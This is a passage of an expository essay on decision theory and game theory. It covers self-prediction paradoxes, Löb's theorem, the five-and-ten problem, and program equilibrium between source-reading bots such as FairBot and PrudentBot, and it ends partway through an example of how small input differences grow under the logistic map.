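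Reversing its first answer doesn't help the predictor, because the chooser can follow that reasoning too and will defy whichever prediction comes last. Scriven argues that a third party watching them could predict what both will do only if the chooser doesn't know what the third party knows, or doesn't mind the third party predicting its choice.

Scriven also points out that programmers could easily make a computer contrapredictive and give it the same information as its predictor. Given enough time to calculate, a clone meets the third condition about as well as anything could, because it has the agent's information and abilities and draws every conclusion the agent draws. Whether it meets the second condition depends on the game. The differing game gives it a reason to defy the prediction, but the twin prisoner's dilemma doesn't by itself.

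Rummens and Cuypers agree that Scriven's predictor fails, but they think he misdescribes the failure. If the universe is deterministic, complete information about its past and its laws does imply what the chooser will do. The predictor fails because it has to make the inference inside that universe, where the chooser can duplicate it. Their shared history plays the same role as the slip of paper in the referendum. This seems right, and it explains how a clone's code and inputs can determine its action even when the agent can't find out what that action is.

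### Who finishes calculating first

Scriven's third condition gives the chooser enough time to duplicate the prediction. Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, argue that this may be impossible if the predictor also has enough time to make it. (This is the same Lewis who thought that the prisoner's dilemma was a Newcomb problem.)

The chooser has to finish the predictor's calculation before it can react and defy the prediction. But the predictor has to finish the chooser's calculation, which includes a duplicate of the predictor's own. So each may need more computing than the other. Suppose each needs one step more than the other has. If the predictor has 1,000 steps, the chooser needs 1,001, but then the predictor needs 1,002. Scriven's argument assumes that both can have enough computing to finish. Lewis and Richardson call this assumption the Compatibility Premise.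 They see no reason to accept it, and they think Scriven's strange conclusion is a good reason to reject it.

The predictor succeeds if the chooser runs out of time first, but can only guess if its own time runs out first. So a powerful enough predictor can predict any given chooser, and a powerful enough chooser can evade any given predictor. Lewis and Richardson suspect that people mistakenly infer from these two harmless claims that both sides could have enough computing power at once. Scriven's argument still fails if the chooser has unlimited time, because the predictor could have unlimited time too, and then neither might ever finish.

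Rummens and Cuypers answer this objection by requiring the predictor to reveal its prediction at a fixed time, well before the chooser has to act. The chooser can then read the prediction without calculating anything. Without a fixed time, a very fast predictor could succeed by waiting until the chooser had no time left to react, but this would hardly count as prediction.

The answer works for the referendum but not for Scriven's chooser, who has no slip to read. The objection therefore still counts against Scriven's claim that there are choosers no one can predict.

 

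Both sides accept the weaker claim that for every embedded predictor there is some chooser it can't predict.

Lewis and Richardson avoid this problem by using a more powerful predictor, but an agent predicting its clone can't be more powerful than the clone, because both have exactly *N* steps. If each tries to finish the other's calculation before making its own choice, both run out of time, because each would need at least *N* + 1 steps.

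### What follows from the paradox

Philosophers disagree about what the paradox reveals, and some of their explanations apply to clones better than others.

*Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael 2019) gives two reasons why a predictor can fail. First, nothing inside a universe could know enough to predict everything in it. However many facts a predictor collects about the past, it also needs to know that there are no others, because something it has missed could still interfere. Second, even a predictor with all the information it needs will fail if every route from its data to the event passes through its own prediction, and the prediction interferes with the event. It has to predict what it will predict, then revise its prediction in light of that, and so on.

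The first part has little bearing on a clone in a sealed simulation, where the agent could in principle have a complete record of the inputs. The second part describes the agent's difficulty well. Ismael adds that such interference can also help. If someone asks a predictor what answer it is about to display, any answer it gives will be true, so it is free to choose.

Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, argues that a predictor with a contrary device in its future can't know the laws of nature. Dorst defends the Humean view that laws summarize everything that ever happens, including what the device will do. Whether or not this explanation works in physics, it doesn't help much with clones, because the rule that governs a clone's choice is a program, which the agent can read before either of them acts.

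Syrakos thinks the apparent paradox is just an impossible instruction. In one example, a row of dominoes is falling, and a heavy block can go in either of two slots. In the first slot it props up the last domino, and in the second it doesn't. Someone must predict whether the last domino will fall, indicating "fall" by putting the block in the first slot and "stand" by putting it in the second. This amounts to asking them to make the domino fall while the block props it up or stand when the block doesn't, and the laws of physics rule out both.

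Syrakos also imagines a computer that simulates the whole room, itself included, and then moves the block to match its prediction. The simulation stalls when it reaches the moment the computer's arm moves, because the movement depends on a result the computer doesn't have yet. If the computer starts from a guess and keeps correcting it, it alternates between "fall" and "stand" forever.

No agent can carry out the instruction "Work out what your clone will do, then do the opposite," but this failure doesn't suggest that anything about the clone is indeterminate. This is probably the best account of the clone case.

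In *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, Takács imagines that Peter has a computer that predicts his decisions from the state of his brain. Reading a prediction changes Peter's brain, so the prediction may no longer hold. Takács draws the stronger conclusion that Peter can never predict his own decisions with certainty. But a changed brain can still make the same decision. If Peter would order the soup whether or not he had read a prediction that he would, that prediction is still correct after he reads it.

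### Can an agent predict its own choice while deliberating?

These arguments support the modest thesis of *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019), that when an agent is free to choose, its action can't always be predicted, even if it doesn't randomise and we have full information about it. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi defended a different and more controversial thesis, that an agent should not assign even a probability to an action while deciding whether to perform it. Levi called this "deliberation crowds out prediction".

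One argument for this starts by linking a person's probability for an event to the odds at which they would bet on it. Rabinowicz (2002) explains in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?* that bets on one's own actions don't work in the usual way. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, but only by 50 cents' worth. A friend offers a bet that costs $1 and pays $10 if they drink coffee. They should accept the bet and drink the coffee. Their willingness to bet depends on how much they stand to gain, so it doesn't show how likely they previously thought they were to drink coffee.

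The other argument, which Levi and Spohn share, is that probabilities for one's own options play no useful role in deliberation. Neither claims that these probabilities are contradictory without further assumptions. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi objects that Rabinowicz had made the thesis sound too strong.

According to Liu and Price, some writers treat the thesis as almost a platitude, while Ahmed, Joyce and Rabinowicz think it is weakly supported or clearly false. Joyce replies that the betting argument rests on a mistaken account of how to measure belief. He accepts that beliefs about one's own acts don't help to justify those acts, but thinks that no plausible account of agency can do without them. Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation welcomes prediction*, rebuts the main arguments for the thesis and suggests several theoretical uses for the probabilities it rules out. Liu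 and Price defend a version of the thesis based on how people answer questions about their own minds. Someone who asks whether they will do something usually answers by considering whether to do it.

The betting argument doesn't seem to establish the thesis. A thermometer that heats the water it touches measures temperature badly, but the water still had a temperature before the thermometer went in. The claim about usefulness is harder to dismiss, at least for choices where the probabilities don't affect the answer.

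If an agent is certain that its clone will act as it does, its probability that the clone sends must equal its probability that it will send. An agent that is 80% confident about one must be 80% confident about the other. If Spohn and Levi are right that an agent should have no probability for its own action while deliberating, it should have none for the clone's action either. An agent can learn about a stranger while leaving its own choice open, but it can't be more certain of its clone's action than of its own.

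In the twin prisoner's dilemma, neither the causal nor the evidential comparison requires the agent to assign a probability to its copy's action. In the differing game, the causal comparison depends on *q*, the agent's probability that the copy chooses heads. Heads is worth 1 − *q* points and tails is worth *q*. If *q* is 0.7, tails looks better. But as the agent comes to favour tails, it has to lower *q*, and once *q* drops below 0.5, heads looks better. The calculation settles only at 0.5, where it gives the agent no reason to prefer either side.

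### The five-and-ten problem

If an agent did learn its own action in advance, it might make a worse decision. The standard example is the five-and-ten problem, which comes from work on agents that can prove theorems about their own source code.

Suppose an agent has to choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. It tries to prove what it will get if it takes each one, and then takes the bill with the higher value. In ordinary logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false. So if the agent has already proved that it will take the five, it can also prove "if I take the ten, I get nothing". It then compares $5 with nothing and takes the five. Its prediction was correct only because it led the agent to make a bad choice.

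Löb's theorem, a result in logic, shows how the agent could prove such a thing. Let *S* be the statement "if the agent takes the five, it gets $5, and if it takes the ten, it gets $0". Suppose the agent acts on the first statement of this form that it proves.

1. If the agent proves *S* first, it takes the five.
2. The first half of *S* is then true, because the five is worth $5. The second half is true because the agent doesn't take the ten.
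3. So the agent's proof system can show that if *S* is provable, *S* is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, a proof system that can show this can also prove *S*.

Whether the agent falls into this trap depends on the order in which it searches for proofs. If it finds the sensible proof first, it takes the ten.

A similar problem arises with probabilities. The probability of an outcome given an act is normally the probability of both divided by the probability of the act. If the agent is certain that it won't take the ten, this means dividing by zero.

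Suppose an agent in the twin prisoner's dilemma proves that its clone will take the thousand. Since the two must match, the agent can also prove that it will take the thousand itself. It can then prove "if I send, the copy takes", because the copy takes in any case. It can also prove "if I send, the copy sends", because the two always match. Both statements are true, because the agent isn't going to send. The first makes sending worth nothing and the second makes it worth a million dollars, and the agent can't decide which to use by logic alone. So even if the agent could predict its clone before choosing, the prediction might undermine its reasoning about what to choose.

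One repair is to add a rule that if the agent ever proves it won't perform some action, it must perform that action immediately. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, the agent can never find such a proof, because finding one would make the conclusion false. The rule deliberately makes the agent contrapredictive so that it can't rule out any of its actions in advance.

### What the agent and others can still know

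The agent can still know that if it cooperates, its clone will too. This follows from the guarantee that their actions match, so the agent can establish it in a few steps without simulating anything.

Other people may be able to predict both actions. Lloyd used to study the menu at a restaurant in Santa Fe at length, then order the same half plate of chile rellenos every time. He felt that anything was possible until he ordered, but his wife always knew what he would choose.

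An operator who runs a third copy on the same inputs, with a computer twice as fast, will finish the same *N* steps in half the time, before the agents do. The agent can't consult the fast computer to get the answer early, because the computer would then have to simulate the consultation too. The operator's calculation can be right even if it finishes after the agents do. Krumm and Müller imagine scanning a cook's apartment in the evening and locking a computer in a safe to simulate what he will make for breakfast. If the computer is slow, its answer will come after he has eaten, but it will be just as accurate.

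The operator does have to keep the result from the agents, because announcing it would give them an input that the third copy didn't have. An announced prediction stays true only if the agents still fulfil it after hearing it, which is the equation *P* = *f*(*P*) again. The operator can truthfully tell an agent that always takes the thousand that it will do so. If an agent does the opposite of whatever it hears, the operator can still predict its action, but can't truthfully tell the agent what it will do.

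## Programs that read each other's code

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, neither agent can affect what the other does. Game theorists also study a version in which the players can affect each other's moves. Each player writes a program that receives the other program's source code and outputs a move, C or D, and the two moves determine the players' payoffs. Preston McAfee described a game of this kind in 1984, J. V. Howard in 1988, Ariel Rubinstein in 1998 and Moshe Tennenholtz in 2004.

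A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Tennenholtz calls a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs a *program equilibrium*. The rules also have to cover programs that never output a move. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, assumes either that every program finishes or that not finishing counts as a default move, such as D.

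When programs read each other's code, submitting a different program changes what the other program reads, and so may change its move. This influence is causal, so even a causal decision theorist should consider it when choosing a program.

The influence disappears if a player can change a program's behaviour without the other side noticing. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues study programs that get only partial information about each other (*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, 2026). They prove that if both players can always swap in a program that acts differently but looks the same to the opponent, the equilibria in which nobody randomises have the same outcomes as in the ordinary game. In the prisoner's dilemma, that outcome is mutual defection.

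### Cooperating only with an identical program

The simplest cooperative program compares the opponent's text with its own. If the two are identical, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. Researchers call it CliqueBot. (A program can include a description of its own text, by a standard programming trick called quining.)

CliqueBot always finishes because it doesn't simulate anything. Two CliqueBots cooperate, so with the dollar figures from the twin case each player gets $1,000,000. CliqueBot defects against any other program, so a player who switches to one gets at most $1,000. Two CliqueBots are therefore a program equilibrium. CliqueBot also never cooperates with a program that defects against it, since it cooperates only with copies of itself.

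Two CliqueBots, like any other clones, make the same move because they have the same code. Neither has to work out what the other will do, because the code specifies which move to make against a copy.

The method extends to other games. Tennenholtz proved that programs of this type can support any payoffs the players could reach by choosing independently, as long as each player gets at least the lowest payoff the others can force on them. If all the texts match, each program plays its part of the agreed plan. If one text differs, the other programs punish the player who submitted it. Game theorists call this kind of result a folk theorem.

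Two CliqueBots both defect if their texts differ by even a single space or a comment, or if one is written in C++ and the other in Python. Two players who want to cooperate and both think of CliqueBot will therefore still fail unless they have agreed on every character. Barasz and colleagues consider giving CliqueBot a list of other acceptable programs, but someone would have to think of all those programs in advance.

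### Pairs that never produce a move

A more flexible program would respond to what its opponent does, however the opponent's code is written. It could find out by running that code, but if both programs do this, they start the endless regress of simulations described earlier.

The philosopher Peter Danielson studied programs that can read and execute each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls some pairs of these programs "incoherent" because they enter endless loops and never make a move. Suppose one program copies its opponent's move and the other does the opposite. No pair of moves satisfies both rules. If both programs copy, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy the rules. The outcome in practice depends on how the programmers wrote the code.

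Danielson favoured a rule called reciprocal cooperation. A program following it cooperates if its opponent would cooperate in response to cooperation and defect in response to defection, and otherwise defects. As stated, the rule may not produce a move when two such programs meet, but Danielson wrote an approximation that cooperates with itself. It also exploits programs that cooperate unconditionally by defecting against them.

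Nigel Howard (not the J. V. Howard who proposed the tournament) had avoided the circle by arranging strategies in levels, so that a strategy could depend only on opposing strategies from lower levels. From the third level up, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, with one player copying the other's move and the other cooperating only with a player who copies. The levels guarantee that every pair of strategies produces a move, but the players still need a way to decide who takes which role.

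### Cooperating when there is a proof

Barasz and colleagues use logic instead of simulation. Their program FairBot receives the opponent's source code and searches for a proof that the opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, which can express statements about programs by encoding the programs as numbers. As long as these axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

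Two FairBots cooperate with each other, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed. This isn't obvious, because each program's cooperation seems to require the other to cooperate first, so one might expect both searches to fail and both programs to defect. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen. All of them at first either guessed defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

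#### Löb's theorem

The proof uses Löb's theorem, which came up earlier in the five-and-ten problem. The theorem says that, for any statement *P*, a proof system that can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true" can also prove *P*. This is surprising because a sound system never proves a falsehood, so the quoted statement is true for every *P*, yet the system can prove it only for statements that it can prove anyway.

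The theorem's proof uses a self-referential sentence *L*: "if *L* is provable, then *P*". We assume the system can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true".

1. Suppose *L* is provable. Then the system can prove what *L* says, namely that if *L* is provable, *P* follows.
2. The system can also check the proof of *L*, so it can prove that *L* is provable.
3. Putting these together, it can prove *P*. By our assumption, *P* is then true.
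4. So if *L* is provable, *P* is true. But that is exactly what *L* says, and the system can carry out steps 1 to 3 itself. It has therefore proved *L*.
5. Since *L* is provable, *P* follows, and the system can prove this too.

For two FairBots, let *P* be "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". If *P* is provable, FairBot's search will find a proof and FairBot will cooperate, which makes *P* true. The proof system can establish this implication from FairBot's code alone, a step that *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) also explains. By Löb's theorem, *P* is therefore provable, so each FairBot finds the proof and cooperates without having to simulate the other.

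#### Cooperating without identical code

Barasz and colleagues also give a proof that doesn't rely on the two programs being the same. Let *A* be "the first program cooperates with the second" and *B* be "the second cooperates with the first". If *A* is provable, the second program finds the proof and cooperates, so *B* is true. Likewise, if *B* is provable, *A* is true. So if "*A* and *B*" is provable, each half is provable, and both are true. By Löb's theorem, "*A* and *B*" is therefore provable.

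FairBots written in different programming languages can therefore cooperate. They can even use different axioms, if the axioms have enough in common to support the argument. This is a large improvement on CliqueBot, because strangers with the same idea no longer need to write identical code.

Two FairBots would also match if both defected. They cooperate because they search for proofs of cooperation. Suppose we reverse the rule, so that a program defects if it finds a proof that its opponent will defect, and otherwise cooperates. The same argument shows that two such programs defect against each other, even though their rule sounds more trusting than FairBot's. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) collect similar surprises in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* and argue that researchers still poorly understand even single games between transparent programs.

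#### Limits on the length of proofs

A search through all possible proofs might never end, so FairBot as described isn't quite a program. Critch replaces it with a version that searches only proofs of up to *k* characters. If *k* is very small, the search fails and the program defects even against one that always cooperates. But Critch proves a version of Löb's theorem for bounded proofs, which shows that two of these programs cooperate whenever *k* is large enough. The result also covers programs with different code and different limits, provided that each cooperates when it finds a proof that the other will, and that each searches longer proofs when its opponent's code is longer.

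Duclaux and colleagues wrote a version of this theory that a computer can check, and used it to settle what happens when bounded FairBot meets its reverse, a question Critch, Dennis and Russell had left open. The reverse defects only if it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other, and turns any proof about them into another valid proof of the same length. So a program and its reverse, unlike two clones, must make opposite moves when they play each other. Since FairBot never cooperates with a defector, FairBot defects and its reverse cooperates.

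### Where proof-based programs fail

FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although FairBot would earn $1,000 more by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to avoid this. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects. It cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against programs that always cooperate.

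In *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues use a deliberately silly example to answer readers who may think it's wrong to exploit a program that trusts everyone. Someone with a cold could "cooperate" with the virus by going out and infecting their friends, in return for the virus not mutating into something worse. Hardly anyone would feel they owed this to the virus.

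PrudentBot's second check needs stronger axioms than the first. To show that FairBot defects against a defector, PrudentBot has to prove that FairBot's proof search will fail. Inconsistent axioms prove everything, so proving that a search fails also proves that the axioms it uses are consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. PrudentBot therefore makes the second check in Peano arithmetic plus the assumption that it is consistent.

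When proofs have a maximum length, a system can prove that a particular search fails, but the proof may exceed that length. Duclaux and colleagues illustrate this with a program that searches for a proof of up to *k* characters that it will defect against itself. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. It can't find such a proof, because it would then cooperate and the proof would be wrong. It therefore defects. If there were always a short proof that a failed search had failed, there would be a short proof that this program defects, and the program would have found it.

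As a result, nobody knows how some pairs of these programs will act. If an opponent cooperates only because its own proof search failed, FairBot may not find a proof of that cooperation within *k* characters. In several cases, the answer depends on an open problem about how long proofs of consistency have to be.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) also raise a practical objection in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. It may be difficult or impossible to prove anything useful about an opponent whose workings are hard to interpret, such as a large neural network, but running it may still be easy.

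### Simulating with a random chance of stopping

In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) found a simple way for a program to simulate its opponent without an endless regress. The program, which later papers call ε-grounded FairBot, receives the opponent's code and cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the resulting move.

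When two of these programs meet, the first may simulate the second, which may simulate the first, and so on, but each program in the chain has a chance ε of stopping. The last program cooperates, the one that simulated it copies that move, and so does every earlier program. Both players therefore always cooperate, even if ε is small.

Let *E* be the expected number of programs in the chain, including the first. There is always one program, and with probability 1 − ε it starts another chain of the same expected length. So

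*E* = 1 + (1 − ε)*E*, which gives *E* = 1/ε.

If ε is 0.05, the expected length of the chain is 20 programs, and the probability that it contains more than 100 is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%.

This is consistent with the earlier argument that a procedure can't contain a complete simulation of itself on the same inputs. Random bits are inputs, and each program in the chain draws its own, so the simulation isn't a copy of the whole calculation and can stop sooner.

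Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated prisoner's dilemmas that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The simulations act as imaginary earlier rounds. A player who submits a program that always defects gains a little because the ε program sometimes cooperates without checking. With the dollar figures, the defector's expected payoff is $1,000 + $1,000,000 × ε, which is $51,000 when ε is 0.05, far less than the $1,000,000 from mutual cooperation. With Oesterheld's payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, the program is in equilibrium with itself for any positive ε up to 2/3.

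The table shows how each design acts against four opponents.

| Program | An exact copy | The same design, written differently | Always cooperates | Always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | Cooperates | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| FairBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| PrudentBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |
| ε-grounded FairBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates with probability ε |

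Players can cooperate without choosing the same design. Oesterheld proved in 2022 that FairBot and the ε program cooperate with each other. If FairBot can prove that the ε program cooperates, FairBot cooperates, and the ε program then cooperates whether it copies FairBot or stops immediately. By Löb's theorem, it follows that both cooperate. PrudentBot can cooperate with them too if it accepts opponents that only usually defect against defectors. CliqueBot doesn't cooperate with any of the others.

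### Simulating more than one opponent

With three players, each program has two opponents. If it stops with probability ε and otherwise simulates both, it starts 2(1 − ε) simulations on average, and each simulated program does the same. When ε is 0.05, that average is 1.9, so the tenth generation contains 1.9¹⁰, or about 613, simulations on average.

Some runs will stop early, but most won't stop at all. Let *h* be the probability that a program eventually finishes. It finishes if it stops immediately or if both of its simulations finish, so

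*h* = ε + (1 − ε)*h*².

The solutions are *h* = 1 and *h* = ε/(1 − ε). Cooper and colleagues show that when ε is below one half, the probability of finishing can't exceed the smaller solution, which is about 5% for ε = 0.05. The program is sure to finish only if ε is at least one half, and at exactly one half its expected running time is still infinite. With ε that large, the program ignores its opponents at least half the time, which makes it easy to exploit.

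In some games, each program can simulate one opponent chosen at random. This works in a three-player prisoner's dilemma where any player who sees a defection can punish everybody by defecting. It doesn't work if the players have to punish only the player who defected first, because seeing player 2 defect doesn't show whether player 2 defected first or was punishing player 3.

#### What shared randomness adds

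Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers between 0 and 1. A program's level is how many numbers come before the first one below ε. If ε is 0.05 and the list begins 0.62, 0.31, 0.90, 0.02, every program is at level 3. Each program then simulates all the players at levels 0, 1 and 2 by giving them the same list with some of the first numbers removed. A program at level 0 acts immediately. Since every simulation is at a lower level than the program that started it, the process must end.

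The programs can then treat the levels as rounds of an imaginary repeated game, identify which player defected first, and punish that player. A simulated program can't detect how many levels are above it, so it can't cooperate only when it is being observed. There may be a huge number of simulations, but most are duplicates, and storing their results keeps the expected running time finite.

With shared randomness, these programs can support any payoffs that the players could reach by coordinating their choices, including random ones, as long as each player gets strictly more than the others could force them down to. This covers almost everything that CliqueBot's method can achieve, without requiring the programs to have identical text.

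If each program has its own private list instead, the process still ends, but the programs can support fewer outcomes. Cooper and colleagues show this with three pirates dividing 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects can take 14 and leave the cooperators with nothing. Any pirate can also hire a lawyer. One lawyer can't stop a defector, but if two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9.

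Suppose pirate 1 submits a program that defects with probability 3/4. The other two programs simulate it using their own random numbers, so each simulation produces a defection with probability 3/4, independently of the other simulation and of pirate 1's actual move. Both hire lawyers only 9/16 of the time. Pirate 1 gets 9 in those cases and an average of 13 in the rest, for an overall average of 10.75. Cooperating would yield only 10, so mutual cooperation isn't an equilibrium. Punishing pirate 1 by defecting doesn't work either, because pirate 1 still averages about 10.66.

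More generally, when a player deviates with probability *q*, each of the others can count on noticing, independently, with a probability of at most about *q*. These programs can support an outcome roughly when no player could gain by deviating under those conditions. In games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action, they can again support almost the full range of outcomes. But Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared randomness, no programs that use their opponents' code only by running it can get the pirates to cooperate. The researchers don't know exactly which outcomes more elaborate simulating programs could support.

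### Choosing a program and choosing a move

Cooperation is possible in program equilibrium but not inevitable, because two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations playing eight different programs, in which the more successful programs became more common. All the starting populations they sampled ended up cooperating fully, and bounded FairBot always survived. The exact result depends on what they assume about matches whose outcomes nobody can yet determine. Under the opposite assumption, about 96% of the populations reached full cooperation.

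In 1987, Binmore suggested modeling players as machines that exchange numbers encoding their complete programs before the game. But according to Barasz and colleagues, he still regarded cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma as irrational. Binmore's requirement that rational players exploit bad play is a fair criticism of CliqueBot as an ideal, since CliqueBot checks only whether an opponent's text is identical to its own. PrudentBot does better, because it defects against opponents that cooperate unconditionally.

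But no program can do as well as possible against every opponent. For any program, someone could write an opponent that defects against that exact text and cooperates with everything else. Adding a comment to the original program would then make this opponent cooperate, which would improve the program's result. So if a rational player must always make the most of its opponent's behaviour, no machine that reveals its code can be perfectly rational. This seems a better reason to doubt that machines are good models of ideally rational players than the fact that some of them cooperate.

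The causal and evidential views can agree about which program to submit but may still disagree about its final move. Critch imagines two FairBots printing their moves at the same time on computers in separate rooms. Each has already proved that the other will cooperate, so a causal theorist may say, as in the twin case, that either would do better by defecting. Critch replies that this outcome is impossible, because FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

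The causal theorist imagines the program departing from its code after the other program has read it. A program that did this would gain $1,000, but the code that the other program read would no longer describe it accurately. The Stanford Encyclopedia raises the same difficulty for people who can see each other's intentions: why expect someone to carry out an intention if they would benefit from ignoring it? Software can avoid this problem if the code that runs is the code that the opponent read. People can't offer each other that guarantee, so *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, treats FairBot as a proof of concept for programs that are transparent in a way humans cannot be.

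## Differences in inputs that look too small to matter

Two agents can run the same code but receive slightly different inputs. One camera may sit a millimetre to the left of the other, or one clock may run a few microseconds ahead. The proof that copies match covers only equal inputs, so it doesn't guarantee that these agents will act alike. They may well do so anyway, depending on how their procedure handles the difference.

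### Descriptions that leave out small differences

Anyone who wants to predict an agent from its code also needs to know its inputs. Usually they have only a coarse description, which leaves out differences below some size. "About 20 degrees" is a coarse description of a temperature, and so is any rounded reading. Let *c*(*x*) be the description of an input *x*. The description predicts the action only if

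*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every *x*′ with *c*(*x*′) = *c*(*x*).

Someone who knows an agent's decision procedure but has only a description of its input can be certain what the agent will do only if the procedure gives the same action for every input that fits the description.

Suppose an agent reads an estimate of how likely the operator is to pay. It sends the million if the estimate is at least 0.5, and otherwise takes the $1,000. The agent's screen shows 0.49996 and its copy's screen shows 0.50004. Both numbers round to 0.500, but the agent takes and the copy sends, so the agent gets $1,001,000 and the copy gets nothing. An observer who knew the whole program, but knew the estimates only to three decimal places, couldn't have predicted either action.

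Numbers from 0.4995 to 0.5005 round to 0.500, and the procedure switches from taking to sending in the middle of that range, at 0.5. The inputs at which a procedure switches actions form its decision boundary. A description of the input fails to predict the action when inputs on both sides of the boundary fit it. A rounded reading of 0.731 is precise enough to predict the action, because every number that rounds to 0.731 is well above 0.5.

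Keeping more decimal places makes the problem rarer. If the estimates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, about one in a thousand rounds to 0.500, and about one in a million rounds to 0.500000. But some readings will be ambiguous however many places the observer keeps.

A much coarser description can work better for prediction if it divides the inputs in the right place. Knowing only whether the input is "at least 0.5" or "below 0.5" is enough to predict the action every time. Cutting off the digits after the third decimal place, instead of rounding, would also work here, because it turns the two readings into 0.499 and 0.500. But the observer has to know where the boundary is. That's easy for a simple threshold, but for a complicated program it may take as much work as running the program on every input that fits the description.

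### How far an input can move

For some procedures, we can calculate how large a difference would be harmless. Suppose the agent computes a score *h*(*x*), sends if the score is zero or more, and takes if it is negative. Suppose also that the score changes by at most *L* for each unit of change in the input:

|*h*(*x*′) − *h*(*x*)| ≤ *L* × |*x*′ − *x*|.

To change the action, the score has to reach or cross zero, so it has to move by at least |*h*(*x*)|. It can't move that far if

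|*x*′ − *x*| < |*h*(*x*)| / *L*.

Any two inputs closer together than this margin therefore give the same action.

In the example with the screens, *h*(*x*) = *x* − 0.5 and *L* is 1. An agent that reads 0.62 has a margin of 0.12, so its copy will also send if the copy's reading is within less than 0.12 of that. An agent that reads 0.50004 has a margin of 0.00004, but the other screen's reading differs by 0.00008, so the margin doesn't guarantee that the copy will also send.

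A large score doesn't by itself protect an agent's decision from small differences in input. If a programmer multiplies every score by 1,000, the score at 0.50004 rises from 0.00004 to 0.04, but *L* also rises to 1,000, so the margin stays the same. Two agents can also make the same decision without meeting the condition. Readings of 0.62 and 0.95 differ by 0.33, well over the margin of 0.12, but both agents send because both readings are on the same side of the boundary.

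For some procedures, even the smallest difference in input can change the action. The program that sends behind even-numbered doors and takes behind odd-numbered ones switches its action from one door to the next. A program could also scramble its whole input, the way websites scramble stored passwords, and then act on the last digit of the result. Changing any one character of the input would then change the action about half the time, so copies of that program would need identical inputs to be sure of acting alike.

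In the twin prisoner's dilemma, a causal agent's score doesn't depend on *q*, the probability it assigns to its copy sending, so two near copies could set *q* at 0.1 and 0.9 and both would take. Lewis's formula gives an evidential agent a score of *A* + *B* − 1 − *r*, where *A* is the probability that the copy takes if the agent takes, *B* is the probability that the copy sends if the agent sends, and *r* is 0.001. An agent that is certain of matching scores 0.999, while a near copy that sets both probabilities at 0.51 scores 0.019 and still sends.

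An agent firmly committed to either theory therefore has a wide margin, but one that can't decide between them may not. If it sends whenever its confidence in the evidential argument is at least 0.5, and that confidence is close to 0.5, a stray thought could make it decide differently from its copy.

Many programs choose among more than two options by scoring each one and picking the highest. *MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) uses a standard version of the margin condition for this case. If a small disturbance changes every score by at most ε, the choice can change only when the top two scores are within about 2ε of each other, because the leading score may fall by ε while the runner-up rises by ε.

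### Small chances over many decisions

A low risk of divergence matters more when the agents make many decisions. Suppose two near copies have a 0.05% chance of acting differently at each decision, given that they have matched so far. The chance that they match throughout *n* decisions is 0.9995ⁿ, so the chance that they have diverged at least once is

1 − 0.9995ⁿ.

If each decision independently has a 0.05% chance of differing between the original and the copy, the chance of at least one difference is about 39% over 1,000 decisions. It passes 50% after about 1,400 decisions and reaches 92% after 5,000. To keep the risk over 1,000 decisions to 1%, the chance per decision would have to be about 0.001%, fifty times smaller.

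This calculation assumes that the agents face a new risk of diverging with each decision. If the only difference between them is a fixed error in one camera, and every decision concerns the same unchanging scene, then the first decision settles all the others and the total risk is still 0.05%. At the other extreme, if each pair of agents could diverge only once, the separate risks would add up to 50%. The total therefore depends on both the average risk per decision and whether the same small difference keeps coming back or new ones keep appearing.

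The first divergence matters most because it usually leaves the agents with different memories. If one agent remembers sending and its copy remembers taking, their inputs are no longer nearly equal, so the 0.05% figure no longer applies.

### Differences that grow

Some procedures enlarge a difference before they act on it. A standard example is the logistic map, a rule that takes a number between 0 and 1 and turns it into another:

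*x* → 4*x*(1 − *x*).

Suppose an agent applies this rule eight times to a reading and sends if the result is at least 0.5. The agent reads 0.300 and its copy reads 0.301.

| Step | From 0.300 | From 0.301 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3000 | 0.3010 | 0.0010 |
| 2 | 0.5376 | 0.5332 | 0.0044 |
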